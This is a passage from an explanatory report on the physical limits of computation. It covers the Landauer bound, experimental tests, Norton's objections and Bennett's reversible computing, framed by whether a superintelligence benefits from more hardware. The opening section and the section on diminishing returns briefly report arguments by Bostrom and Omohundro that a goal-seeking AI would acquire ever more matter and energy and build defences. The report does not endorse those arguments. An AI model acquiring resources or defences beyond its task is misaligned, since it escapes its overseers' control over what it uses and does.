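# Physical limits of computation and whether a superintelligence gains from more hardware

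## What the question is and how to measure computation

The laws of physics limit what any computer of a given mass and power supply can compute. Physicists and engineers have studied these limits on speed, memory and energy since at least 1961. The limits bear on whether a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would gain from more and more hardware, and whether it would need it.

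### Two arguments about hardware

One argument starts from the premise that intelligence takes computation, and every step of computation takes some matter and energy. Engineers can reduce the amount each step takes, but only down to a physical limit. Near that limit, a more intelligent machine has to be larger or draw more power. If each gain in intelligence also takes more computation than the last, resource use rises faster than intelligence does.

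Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate the power such a machine would need. They multiplied the 12 watts of a human brain by 2.7 × 10¹³ for the lower efficiency of computers, then by three for a margin of superiority over humans. This gives about 10¹⁵ watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. A machine that has to outdo all eight billion human brains together would need nearly 8 × 10²⁴ watts. The efficiency factor comes from a supercomputer simulation of mouse brain tissue in fine biological detail, so it reflects the energy needed to imitate cells, which a language model does not do. Stiefel and Coggan answer that any design must still carry out the same amount of computation as the brain, and their estimate depends almost entirely on that premise. They also assume present-day semiconductor technology, and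 they do not claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues on different grounds that even a superintelligence that could think well with modest hardware would have uses for more, because matter and energy can serve almost any goal. For example, it could run faster or build defences. The claim that a superintelligence needs more resources is separate from the claim that it has a use for them, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

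The opposing argument starts from the history of computing, in which progress has meant processing more information with less matter. There seems to be a lot of room for this to continue. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, points out that a conventional computer uses billions of electrons to register a single bit, although experimenters have already built small quantum devices that use one quantum degree of freedom per bit. On this view, a more intelligent machine could be smaller. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, proposes that advanced intelligence everywhere moves into ever smaller and denser domains rather than spreading through space. The argument doesn't depend on this speculation. It requires only that the minimum physical resources needed for computation be far below what today's hardware uses, or that better methods can get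 more out of each step.

An AI can both acquire more hardware and use its existing hardware more efficiently. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects a goal-seeking AI to do both, since an efficiency gain takes a one-time effort and benefits the system for the rest of its life. The AI industry already does both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in its data collection *AI energy use* that the energy efficiency of AI chips improved by roughly 40% a year. Over the same period, the power needed to train a leading model was still doubling annually, as of 2025. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the computing speed behind those training runs grew about 2.8-fold a year, if the chips in use improved as fast as the average.

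### Bits, joules and kelvins

A *bit* is the information in a choice between two possibilities, usually written 0 and 1. A *logical operation* takes one or more bits and produces others by a fixed rule. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. AND gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and FANOUT makes two copies of a bit. Combining these operations repeatedly can produce any function of bits, as Lloyd explains, so a physical limit on elementary operations also limits whole computers.

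AI engineers usually count in a larger unit, the *floating-point operation* (FLOP), which is one multiplication or addition of numbers in a format similar to scientific notation. Each FLOP consists of many logical operations, and longer numbers require more of them. AI chips work with numbers of 4, 8 or 16 bits, among other formats. A FLOP figure means little without the format, because multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes far fewer logical operations than multiplying two 16-bit numbers.

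Energy is measured in *joules* and power in *watts*, where one watt is one joule per second. FLOP per joule is therefore the same as FLOP per second per watt, which is the form chip makers tend to quote. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) rates the H100, an NVIDIA AI chip, at up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers.

Scientists measure temperature in *kelvins*, which start at absolute zero; 300 kelvin is about 27 °C. Temperature matters here because it sets the energy scale of random thermal motion, kT, which is the temperature T multiplied by the Boltzmann constant k. The BIPM, which maintains the international system of units, gives k as exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin on its *SI unit* page for the kelvin. At 300 kelvin, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Signals with much less energy than this are hard to distinguish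 from noise.

*Entropy* is the least familiar of these ideas, but it comes down to counting. A physical system can be in some number W of distinct states, and its entropy is the logarithm of that number:

S = k ln W

The logarithm is there because the numbers of states multiply when systems combine. Eight on-off switches have 2⁸ = 256 possible states. Adding another eight gives 256 × 256 = 65,536 states but only doubles the memory, from 8 bits to 16. A system with W states can register log₂ W bits, so an entropy S corresponds to S/(k ln 2) bits. The same formula underlies the Landauer bound, the least heat that erasing one bit must release.

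An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million, and half of one is a factor of about 3.2. Estimates of physical limits can easily be wrong by an order of magnitude or so. An error of that size matters little if hardware is estimated to be six orders of magnitude below a limit, but if the estimate is only one order, hardware may already be close to the limit.

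### Four ways to rate a computer

There are several ways to measure how powerful a computer is, and much of the dispute about superintelligence and hardware comes from confusing them. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), a paper on environments that could support computation, treats the number of available states, the rate at which they can change and the supply of energy as distinct constraints. For AI, we also need to measure how well a system uses its operations.

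| Quantity | Example of a unit | What sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule | 16-bit FLOP per joule | The heat from erasing bits, for computers that erase them |
| Operations per second per kilogram | 16-bit FLOP per second per kilogram | The energy in the kilogram that is available for computing |
| Bits stored per kilogram | Bits per kilogram | The number of distinguishable states, that is, entropy |
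| Useful results per operation | Problems solved per 16-bit FLOP | The mathematics of the task |

Improving one of these measures can make another worse. Circuits that run slowly at very low voltage may use a hundred times less energy, according to Markov's 2014 review in *Nature*, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*. Such a circuit does more operations per joule but fewer per second per kilogram. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether energy or time is scarce. Storage is a separate measure, since a memory card in a drawer holds its bits without performing any operations.

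The last row is the hardest to interpret. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article from an investment firm, describes how three software changes raised the speed of an AMD chip running the language model Qwen3.5 from 192 tokens (fragments of words) per second in February to 3,660 in May. The same model needs roughly the same arithmetic for each token, so the chip had probably spent most of its time in February waiting for data. Results per operation the chip was *rated* to perform rose nineteenfold, but results per operation it actually *performed* may have hardly changed. A better algorithm, one that reaches the same answer in fewer steps, would raise both.

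Whole fleets of chips show a similar gap. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. His measure, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Counting only operations would have missed a good part of the growth.

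One formula puts most of this together. *Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better software, relative to some fixed starting point. Since physical computation is energy times efficiency,

effective compute = joules × FLOP per joule × software gain

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, divide AI progress along these lines. Producing more chips raises the number of joules that go into computing, better chip technology raises FLOP per joule, and better software raises the final factor. Of these, only using more joules draws more on the world's resources. So the two arguments differ mainly over how far efficiency and software can improve before further progress requires more chips and energy.

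### What "diminishing returns" can mean

An input has diminishing returns when each further unit of it adds less output than the last. The term is meaningful only when both the input and the output are specified, and in discussions of superintelligence it refers to at least three different pairs.

As hardware nears a physical limit, the same engineering effort yields a smaller improvement in operations per joule. This matters only if the limit is close. Markov distinguishes tight limits, which obstruct long-term improvement, from loose ones, which are so far away that designers can ignore them.

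A second claim is that ten times as much computation may make a system only slightly more capable at its task. The third is about how useful more capability is to the agent that has it. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources only to check again that there really are 32.

A small example with invented numbers shows that each of these can hold alone. Take a machine that solves chess problems for a fee.

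- **Only efficiency runs into a ceiling.** The chips already reach 90% of the greatest possible number of operations per joule, so no amount of engineering can add more than another 11%. The problems are all equally hard, however. Twice the computation, from twice the energy, solves twice as many, and the customer pays the same for each.
- **Only capability lags behind computation.** The chips are far below the ceiling and their efficiency doubles on schedule. The customer now wants deeper analysis, and each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the positions to examine by thirty. Thirty times the computation buys one more move. The customer pays the same for every extra move, so the benefit keeps pace with the capability.
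- **Only benefit lags behind capability.** The chips are again far below the ceiling and the problems equally hard, but the customer has just a hundred of them. A machine with twice the computation could solve twice as many in an hour. After the hundredth, nobody wants the answers.

Small changes to the example reverse the practical conclusion. Suppose that in the second case, the fee is replaced by a match in which the player who looks one move further wins the whole prize. Looking that extra move ahead still requires thirty times the computation, but it may now be worthwhile. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more generally that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate return. It is responding to critics who infer that AI must remain weak because the computation needed for hard problems rises steeply.

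Diminishing returns alone also don't determine when to stop, because that depends on what the next unit costs. Bostrom's paperclip maker would keep acquiring resources for its checks, however little each check was worth, as long as it had no better use for them. Costs also change, and according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history.

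### A machine of one kilogram

This report compares the limits using an example machine that has a mass of one kilogram, draws one kilowatt and stays at 300 kelvin. Lloyd also considered a one-kilogram computer, but he allowed it to convert its entire mass into energy for computing, which gives it far more energy than a one-kilowatt supply would.

The machine takes in 1,000 joules each second and, because its temperature holds steady, must give off the same amount as heat. In units of thermal energy, this is about 2.4 × 10²³ kT per second. To calculate any limit involving heat, we divide this number by the heat released per operation. If the machine matched the H100's rated efficiency, it would perform 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. This is a modest baseline because newer chips are more efficient.

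The estimate then goes in this order:

1. Find the least energy that erasing a bit takes at 300 kelvin, and divide one kilowatt by it. The answer is a number of erasures per second.
2. Ask how much of a computation could avoid erasing bits, because this ceiling does not apply to that part.
3. Work out from the kilogram alone the highest speed and the largest memory that physics permits, whatever the power supply.
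4. Allow for the difficulty of getting heat out of the machine and signals across it.
5. Convert erasures into FLOP in a stated number format, and count the orders of magnitude between the ceiling and present hardware. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures for each 8-bit FLOP.
6. Compare the machine with the human brain, which runs on far less than a kilowatt.
7. Find out what additional computation buys in capability, and what the capability is worth. Physics cannot supply this step, and without it no ceiling settles whether a superintelligence would need more matter.

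## The minimum energy to erase a bit

Erasing a bit means resetting it to a fixed value, whatever it held before. The minimum energy this requires, called the Landauer bound, is kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. The bound follows from counting the states of a very simple memory.

### From two wells to kT ln 2

A particle in a box can store one bit if the floor of the box has two dips, called *wells*, with a ridge, or *barrier*, between them. A particle in the left well stands for 0 and one in the right well for 1. Thermal motion shakes the particle inside its well but rarely carries it over the barrier, so the bit usually keeps its value. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 without first looking at which well the particle is in.

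1. Before the reset, the particle is equally likely to be in either well. If each well allows w microscopic states, the box has 2w possible states and an entropy of k ln 2w.
2. After the reset, the particle is in the left well. Only w states remain, and the entropy is k ln w.
3. The entropy of the box has therefore fallen by k ln 2w − k ln w = k ln 2.
4. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the box and its surroundings does not fall on average. The surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
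5. Surroundings at temperature T that absorb heat Q gain entropy Q/T. So Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The result does not depend on w or on the size or material of the memory. It does require three conditions, which D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) list in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*: the memory is in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, its average energy is the same before and after, and a 0 allows as many microscopic states as a 1. Since the memory's average energy does not change, all the heat that leaves must be supplied as work by the power supply.

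*Nonequilibrium information erasure below kTln2* (2018) shows in theory that erasing a bit can take less than kT ln 2 of energy when the memory starts out of equilibrium, because the energy and order already in the memory supply part of what erasure requires. This doesn't help a machine that runs continuously, because it has to prepare that starting state again before each erasure.

A single gas molecule in a box shows how to approach the bound. Removing the partition between the two halves lets the molecule move through the whole box, and a piston then slowly pushes in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. A one-molecule gas of volume V has pressure kT/V, so compressing it from V to V/2 takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which passes into the surroundings as heat.

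The bound is named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer. In his 1961 paper, *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, he began with a reset that seems to avoid the bound but requires knowing which well the particle is in. If it is in the wrong well, someone can push it up the barrier and hold it back on the way down, recovering all the energy. If it is already in the right well, they do nothing. These are two different procedures, but a computer's circuits apply the same push whatever the data.

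Landauer showed that no fixed push could bring the particle to the same well from either side without friction. Frictionless motion can also run in reverse, and in reverse a particle starting from one position at one velocity would have to end up in two different places, but mechanics allows it only one path. Some friction is therefore needed to erase the difference between the two histories. Landauer added that his reasoning gave a minimum but did not guarantee that any device could reach it.

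The one-kilogram machine, running on one kilowatt, can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second, which is one kilowatt divided by 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

### Maxwell's demon

The bound also settled an old puzzle about the second law. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, that watches the molecules of a gas and opens and closes a trapdoor between two chambers. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, it makes one chamber hot and the other cold without doing any work. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, violating the second law.

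In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, notes which side the molecule is on, and lets it push the partition back like a piston. The expansion turns kT ln 2 of heat into work. The demon seems able to repeat the cycle forever.

Bennett (1982) attributed the demon's energy use to erasing its memory. The demon can in principle measure the molecule's position reversibly, but its memory then holds "left" or "right", and it has to erase that record before storing the next one. Erasure takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, exactly the amount the demon gained. For decades before Bennett's paper, the usual explanation was that the demon must use energy to look at the molecule.

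### Tests with beads and magnets

Nobody tested the bound directly for fifty years, because 10⁻²¹ joules is far too little heat to measure by ordinary means. Physicists eventually tested it by calculating the heat from the motion of a particle and the forces on it.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account of the first such test, published in 2012. The memory was a silica bead two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam made the two wells by jumping between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second. At high laser power the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 50 minutes to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the barrier was 2.2 kT, moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards one well, then stopped the cell and restored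 the barrier.

They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting. The longer the push took, the less heat the erasure released, and the average followed the curve

Q = kT ln 2 + B/τ

where τ is the duration of the push and B is 8.15 kT·seconds. On this curve a five-second erasure releases about 2.3 kT and a thirty-second one about 1 kT. A fit that did not assume the Landauer value for very slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, where ln 2 is 0.693. The error on each point was about 0.15 kT.

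The erasures were not perfect, however. The bead sometimes ended in the wrong well, and a partial erasure has a lower bound. If it succeeds with probability p, the least heat is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

At 80% success, the minimum is only 0.19 kT, and the measured average was 0.26 kT. For the main result, Bérut and colleagues tuned the push to succeed at least 95% of the time and averaged only the runs that ended in the correct well. This approximation is reasonable, but it leaves some doubt about a result that depends on a few hundredths of kT.

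Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed most of that doubt. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located a particle 200 nanometres across, a computer calculated the force that a two-well landscape would exert there, and electrodes applied it. Because the wells existed only in software, the barrier between them could be raised to 13 kT, high enough for complete erasure. The work of erasure, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

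They also ran a control, which I think is the most telling part of the experiment.

When the barrier went down and up in the same way but without the tilt towards one well, the particle ended up on either side at random, so nothing was erased. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of work. Moving the barrier therefore takes almost no work, and significant work is needed only when two possible states become one.

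Nanoscale magnets are closer to practical storage. *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* reports that the energy lost in resetting them agreed with the Landauer bound to within two standard deviations.

Experiments have also tested Landauer's principle in quantum systems. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes one that confirmed it for a single atom. In 2025 Aimet and colleagues used ultracold gases to test a generalised form of the principle, which relates the entropy change in one part of a quantum system to the energy that part passes to the rest. Their measurements matched the theory, which supports this relation for many interacting quantum particles. The experiment did not erase a bit, so it provides little evidence about the figure of kT ln 2.

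### A superconducting bit at about five times the bound

A bead that takes half a minute to reset is too slow for a computer. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Fridman, Keren and colleagues studied a much faster system, a superconducting vortex, which is a tiny whirl of current around a thread of magnetic field. In a niobium film 55 nanometres thick, cooled to 4.2 kelvin, vortices stick to small irregularities. Two irregularities close together form a pair of wells, and the vortex's position can represent a bit.

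The experimenters pushed a vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor 300 nanometres above the film. The sensor could detect movements of less than a nanometre. They calculated the work per cycle from the force and how far the vortex's motion lagged behind it. In the best pair of wells, the work was as low as four times kT ln 2. At 4.2 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 4 × 10⁻²³ joules.

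A complete cycle moves the vortex across the barrier twice, always from a known side, so it differs from an erasure. Resetting a random bit requires one crossing, and only half the time. Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated an erasure with the same wells. The energy required was about five times the bound at 150 kilohertz, and they estimate about ten times at 250 megahertz, roughly the fastest the vortex could move. Nobody has yet measured the widely reported factor of five, which comes from a model that fits the measurements well.

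The best pair of wells also makes a poor memory. Its barrier is so low that the vortex hopped across on its own about 7,000 times a second, so a stored bit would last roughly a tenth of a millisecond. In the pair that dissipated the most, the simulated vortex almost never hopped on its own.

Amir (2026) points out in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that the energy used for cooling considerably reduces the device's apparent million-fold advantage over today's chips. Moving one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to 300 kelvin takes at least (300 − 4.2)/4.2, or about 70, joules of work. An erasure that releases 2 × 10⁻²² joules at 4.2 kelvin therefore uses at least 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules in total, which is five times the Landauer bound at 300 kelvin and exactly cancels the gain from working at the lower temperature.

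This holds for any cold computer that releases its heat into a warm room. With a perfect refrigerator, the one-kilowatt machine could perform about 7 × 10²² vortex erasures per second. With a refrigerator a fifth as efficient, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²². Cooling does not raise the maximum erasure rate, though it may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as letting a superconductor work.

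### Why real erasure costs more

The bound applies to erasure that takes unlimited time. Finishing sooner produces extra heat through friction. For a particle moving through a fluid, the least extra heat is

extra heat ≥ γd²/τ

Here γ is the friction coefficient, τ is the time allowed and d² is the average squared distance the particle must travel. Halving the time doubles the extra heat.

The bead experiment can be used to check this formula. The friction coefficient of a bead that size in water is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms per second. Half the beads have to move one micrometre and the rest can stay where they are, so d² is half a square micrometre. The formula then gives a minimum of about 2 kT for a one-second erasure. The measured value of B corresponds to about 8 kT, which is four times the minimum. That is plausible because the experimenters tuned the push by hand.

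If the one-kilogram machine used such beads, their slowness would severely limit it. A kilogram of them holds about 10¹⁴ bits. At thirty seconds per erasure, the machine would perform about 4 × 10¹² erasures per second and draw less than a ten-millionth of a watt. Nearly all of its kilowatt would go unused, because its mass would limit the erasure rate more tightly than its power supply.

Shrinking both the particle and the distance d a thousandfold cuts the energy penalty for fast erasure by a factor of 10⁹, because the penalty is proportional to d² and to friction, which falls in proportion to the particle's size. If that scaling held down to nanometres, an erasure could finish in ten nanoseconds with less than one extra kT of energy. Speed alone therefore doesn't force a computer with small parts to operate far above the bound.

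Limiting errors also takes energy. Landauer analysed a simple switch that lowers one well relative to the other, lets the particle drop in and loses the difference in energy, E, as heat. Even after a long wait, thermal motion leaves the particle in the wrong well with probability of about exp(−E/kT). To bring the error rate down to ε, the switch has to dissipate about kT ln(1/ε).

The example machine performs so many operations that it needs a very low error rate. If it can tolerate one error in 10²² erasures, each erasure takes about 51 kT, or 73 times the Landauer bound, and the maximum rate falls from 3.5 × 10²³ to about 5 × 10²¹ erasures per second. The machine would still make an error about every two seconds.

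A better procedure can avoid most of this. Jun and colleagues tilted the landscape, raised the barrier while it was still tilted, and only then removed the tilt. Done slowly, this returns most of the energy that went into the tilt, and the high barrier keeps the particle in place. Reliability requires a lot of energy to flow in and out of the bit, but in principle the machine need not turn it all into heat. Storing a bit also requires a high barrier. If thermal motion gives a particle 10¹² chances a second to escape, as in the vortex simulations, keeping it in its well for about a year takes a barrier of about 45 kT. The barrier energy becomes heat at each reset unless the design recovers it.

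Recent theory puts time, energy and accuracy into one formula. Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, consider machines that compute by letting a noisy physical system settle and then sampling its state. They start from the friction bound above, with d generalised to the least distance over which a whole probability distribution has to move. (They write the constant in front differently.) Their result has the form

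extra heat × total time × (1 − Q) ≥ a constant

where Q is a quality score between 0 and 1. It rises with the share of the time that goes into sampling, which leaves less time for driving the system gently. Raising Q from 0.5 to 0.9 in the same total time makes the minimum extra heat five times larger.

*The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat* (AlMasri, 2026) analyses devices that represent 0 and 1 by the temperature of a small reservoir. Fluctuations in that temperature set a minimum error rate, which a larger reservoir lowers but more dissipation does not. Because this is an unusual way of encoding bits, the result does not carry over directly to transistors.

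Ordinary computers use many orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer bound. Rolandi and colleagues attribute this gap to practical overheads, including voltage switching, leakage currents, precise timing and moving data. The energy requirements described above do not explain it.

### Norton's objections

Most physicists accept the bound, but the philosopher of science John Norton has long argued that the usual proofs do not work. In 1999, he and John Earman raised one objection about Maxwell's demon. If the demon is an ordinary physical system that obeys the second law, it cannot break that law, and a principle about information adds nothing. If it does not obey the second law, no principle derived from that law can stop it.

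Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, considers the best objection to be that Landauer's principle is circular because it assumes the second law, and largely concedes it. He argues that the principle still explains where in the cycle the demon must expend energy. The circularity also does little to weaken the bound as a limit on computers, since anyone who accepts the second law can use it to derive the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

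Earman and Norton also described a demon that seems never to erase anything. It follows one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and each program leaves the memory in the same state. Bennett replies that both programs then return to the same first instruction. This merges two possible histories into one, which amounts to erasure.

In 2005 Norton argued that the standard proof counts entropy incorrectly. A memory cell that holds data is definitely in one state, even if nobody knows which. The proof pools cells holding 0 with cells holding 1 and treats them as if the particle in each cell could move between the wells representing 0 and 1. In Norton's view, our ignorance of a bit's value is not thermodynamic entropy, and resetting the bit need not reduce thermodynamic entropy.

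James Ladyman and colleagues answered in 2007 with a proof that avoids the pooling. They joined a memory to a one-molecule gas and considered a complete cycle that records the molecule's position, uses the record to extract kT ln 2 of work, and then resets the memory. If the reset took less than kT ln 2 of work on average, the cycle would turn heat into work with no other effect. The bound therefore follows from a statistical version of the second law, which allows such a gain in occasional runs but not on average.

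Norton responded that such proofs rely on idealised steps that cannot happen at the scale of molecules, because pistons and partitions that small jitter too. Making any step finish rather than drift back creates entropy, at least k ln O for odds of O to 1 in favour of finishing. Odds of only 20 to 1 take at least 3 kT of energy, more than four times the Landauer bound, whether or not the step erases anything. If he is right, the bound is true but irrelevant, because overcoming fluctuations always takes more energy.

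Stochastic thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work in systems small enough to fluctuate, partly answers the objection that proofs of the Landauer bound ignore fluctuations in the *memory*. The central result here, the Jarzynski equality, relates the work in a process, averaged in a particular way over all its random outcomes, to the change in free energy. Bérut and colleagues use it to derive the Landauer bound, including the version for partial erasure, while accounting for fluctuations. In some runs of their experiment, the bead released less than kT ln 2 of heat, or even absorbed heat, so the bound holds only on average.

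The experiment by Jun and colleagues does not fully answer Norton's point about the equipment, because it counted the work done on the particle but deliberately left out the camera, computer and lamp, which used vastly more energy. The dispute is about whether a control system could ever use little enough energy to ignore. One reason to think so is that a single control signal can drive a great many bits at once, so the energy needed to make it go forward is shared among them. No experiment has yet shown a complete machine that does this near the bound.

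The ceiling for the one-kilogram machine holds unless Norton is right about the entropy count and the second-law proof by Ladyman and colleagues also fails. The argument from fluctuations could only lower the ceiling. It is a stronger objection to computing without erasure, because it sets a minimum energy for steps that are supposed to need almost none.

### The bound is not a price on every operation

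The kT ln 2 minimum applies to erasing a bit, not to every logical operation or every time a computer measures, copies or moves a bit. A NOT operation loses no information, because its input can be worked out from its output, and neither does copying a bit into a blank register. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* cites an experiment in which moving charge through a resistor, without erasing any information, dissipated far less energy than kT ln 2. People often mistakenly apply the minimum to all these operations, and Bennett finds versions of this belief in John von Neumann, Dennis Gabor and Léon Brillouin.

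What counts is the information that disappears. D'Ambrosia and colleagues write the minimum as

kT ln 2 × (bits of entropy in the input − bits of entropy in the output)

For an AND with two random inputs, the input has 2 bits of entropy. The output is 1 only a quarter of the time, which gives it 0.81 bits. The operation loses 1.19 bits, for a minimum of 0.82 kT. (Landauer worked through a small machine built around an AND and gave 1.18 kT, which is the number of bits without the factor of ln 2.)

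The formula can also give too low a figure for a real computer. Most of the bits in a running program are not random, because the program and its input determine them. An ideal device could reset these bits without releasing heat, as in Landauer's example of the particle whose position is known. Bennett notes that a circuit that resets every bit in the same way still releases the heat, even though the data had no entropy to lose. For such hardware, every reset counts toward the ceiling of 3.5 × 10²³ per second, however predictable the bit was.

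## Computing without erasing information

The one-kilogram machine can erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second, but this limits its computing speed only if its operations erase bits. *Reversible computing* uses steps whose outputs determine their inputs, so no information is lost and the Landauer bound does not apply. These steps still release some heat, but they release less when they run more slowly, so a reversible computer can gain speed from extra matter even without extra power.

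### A gate that keeps its inputs

An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs (00, 01 and 10), so an output of 0 does not show which of these was the input. IEEE's *Reversible Computing*, an overview of the field, calls a computation reversible if and only if each output comes from exactly one input. No gate with two inputs and one output can meet this condition, because a single bit cannot distinguish four cases.

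The *Toffoli gate*, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, takes three bits, a, b and c, and outputs three bits. It leaves a and b unchanged and flips c only if both are 1. So 110 becomes 111, 111 becomes 110, and the other six inputs stay the same. All eight outputs are different, and applying the gate a second time undoes it.

The third output of a Toffoli gate is a AND b if c starts at 0, and the opposite, NAND, if c starts at 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone, so reversible gates can compute anything that ordinary gates can. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that the heat a Toffoli gate releases has no fundamental lower limit.

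However, the gate has three outputs where AND has one, and the extra bits accumulate. Resetting them to free the memory would release the heat that the gate avoided. Landauer saw this problem in the 1960s and concluded that reversible computing was a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).

### Bennett's method

His colleague at IBM, Charles Bennett, found a way to clear the extra bits without erasing them. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), he proposed that the machine compute the answer while saving every intermediate result, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the computation backwards.

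For example, suppose a machine has to find out whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. It has two scratch bits, s₁ and s₂, and a result bit r, all of which start at 0. If a, b and c are in fact all 1, the computation goes like this:

| Stage | Step | s₁ | s₂ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | Flip s₁ if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | Flip s₂ if s₁ and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
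| Copy | Flip r if s₂ is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run backwards | Flip s₂ if s₁ and c are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run backwards | Flip s₁ if a and b are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine ends with the inputs, the answer and clean scratch memory, without ever resetting a bit. Each scratch bit returns to 0 because the machine repeats the flip that changed it. The same steps clean the scratch bits whatever the inputs are, because the scratch data is determined by the inputs, which the machine still has.

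An ordinary circuit would need two AND gates for this task, whereas the reversible one takes five steps. For a long computation, the number of steps roughly doubles. (Bennett's exact count for n ordinary steps and an answer of length l is 4n + 4l + 5, but his machine splits each ordinary step into two.)

Memory is the bigger problem, because the machine has to store a record of all n steps before it can start going backwards. A computation of 10¹² steps that ordinarily needs a million memory cells would need a million times as many to hold the record.

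Bennett reduced this extra memory by splitting the computation into m segments. The machine runs each segment, saves a copy of its working memory, runs the segment backwards to clear the record, and reuses the space. With s cells of working memory, the record takes n/m cells and the saved copies take ms. The total reaches its minimum of 2√(ns) when m = √(n/s). In the example, a thousand segments reduce the extra memory from 10¹² cells to 2 × 10⁹, but the machine performs each step four times, twice forwards and twice backwards, because it also has to clear the saved copies. Bennett improved the trade-off between time and memory again in 1989, and Quanta Magazine reports that other researchers have since found further savings in both.

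The machine usually has to keep its input as well, because different inputs can lead to the same answer. But if the answer determines the input, as when encrypting a message with a known key, the machine can clear the input too. Bennett gives a longer procedure for doing this, which uses a second program that computes the input from the output.

### What the machine must still erase

Running a computation backwards clears only data the machine could compute again. It cannot clear random data from outside the computation, which thermal noise constantly produces. When the machine corrects an error, the record of which bit flipped moves into the correcting circuit's memory, and the machine eventually has to erase that record.

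Rare errors contain little information, though. If one operation in a million goes wrong at random, the errors contain about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits per operation. If the one-kilogram machine erased only that much, at the Landauer bound, it could still perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations per second, about 50,000 times the limit for a machine that erases a bit at every step.

No design has avoided this. In *Conservative Logic* (1982), Toffoli and Edward Fredkin set out a theory of computing that respects the reversibility of physical laws, and imagined a computer made of colliding balls that would run at full speed without releasing any heat. Bennett's 1982 review, *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, explains why it would fail. Each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path, so an initial error of one part in 10¹⁵ makes the motion unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Even with perfect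 balls, changing tidal forces from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would ruin the computation within a few hundred collisions. Keeping the balls on course would require repeated corrections, which release heat.

A machine that takes in new data from a camera cannot store all of it forever. Once the inputs are gone, it can no longer run backwards to clear the answers it computed from them, so discarding those answers also requires erasing them.

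Preparing the blank memory that Bennett's method starts with also takes energy. Resetting a petabyte of random data takes only 23 microjoules at the Landauer bound, so doing this once is no obstacle. But a machine that keeps filling blank memory with unwanted data is in effect using up fuel. Bennett points out that a tape full of zeros can do work as it becomes random, just as compressed gas can as it expands.

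If a fraction φ of operations erases a bit, the Landauer ceiling for the one-kilogram machine becomes 3.5 × 10²³/φ operations per second. At one erasure per thousand operations, the ceiling is 3.5 × 10²⁶.

### Slower steps, less heat

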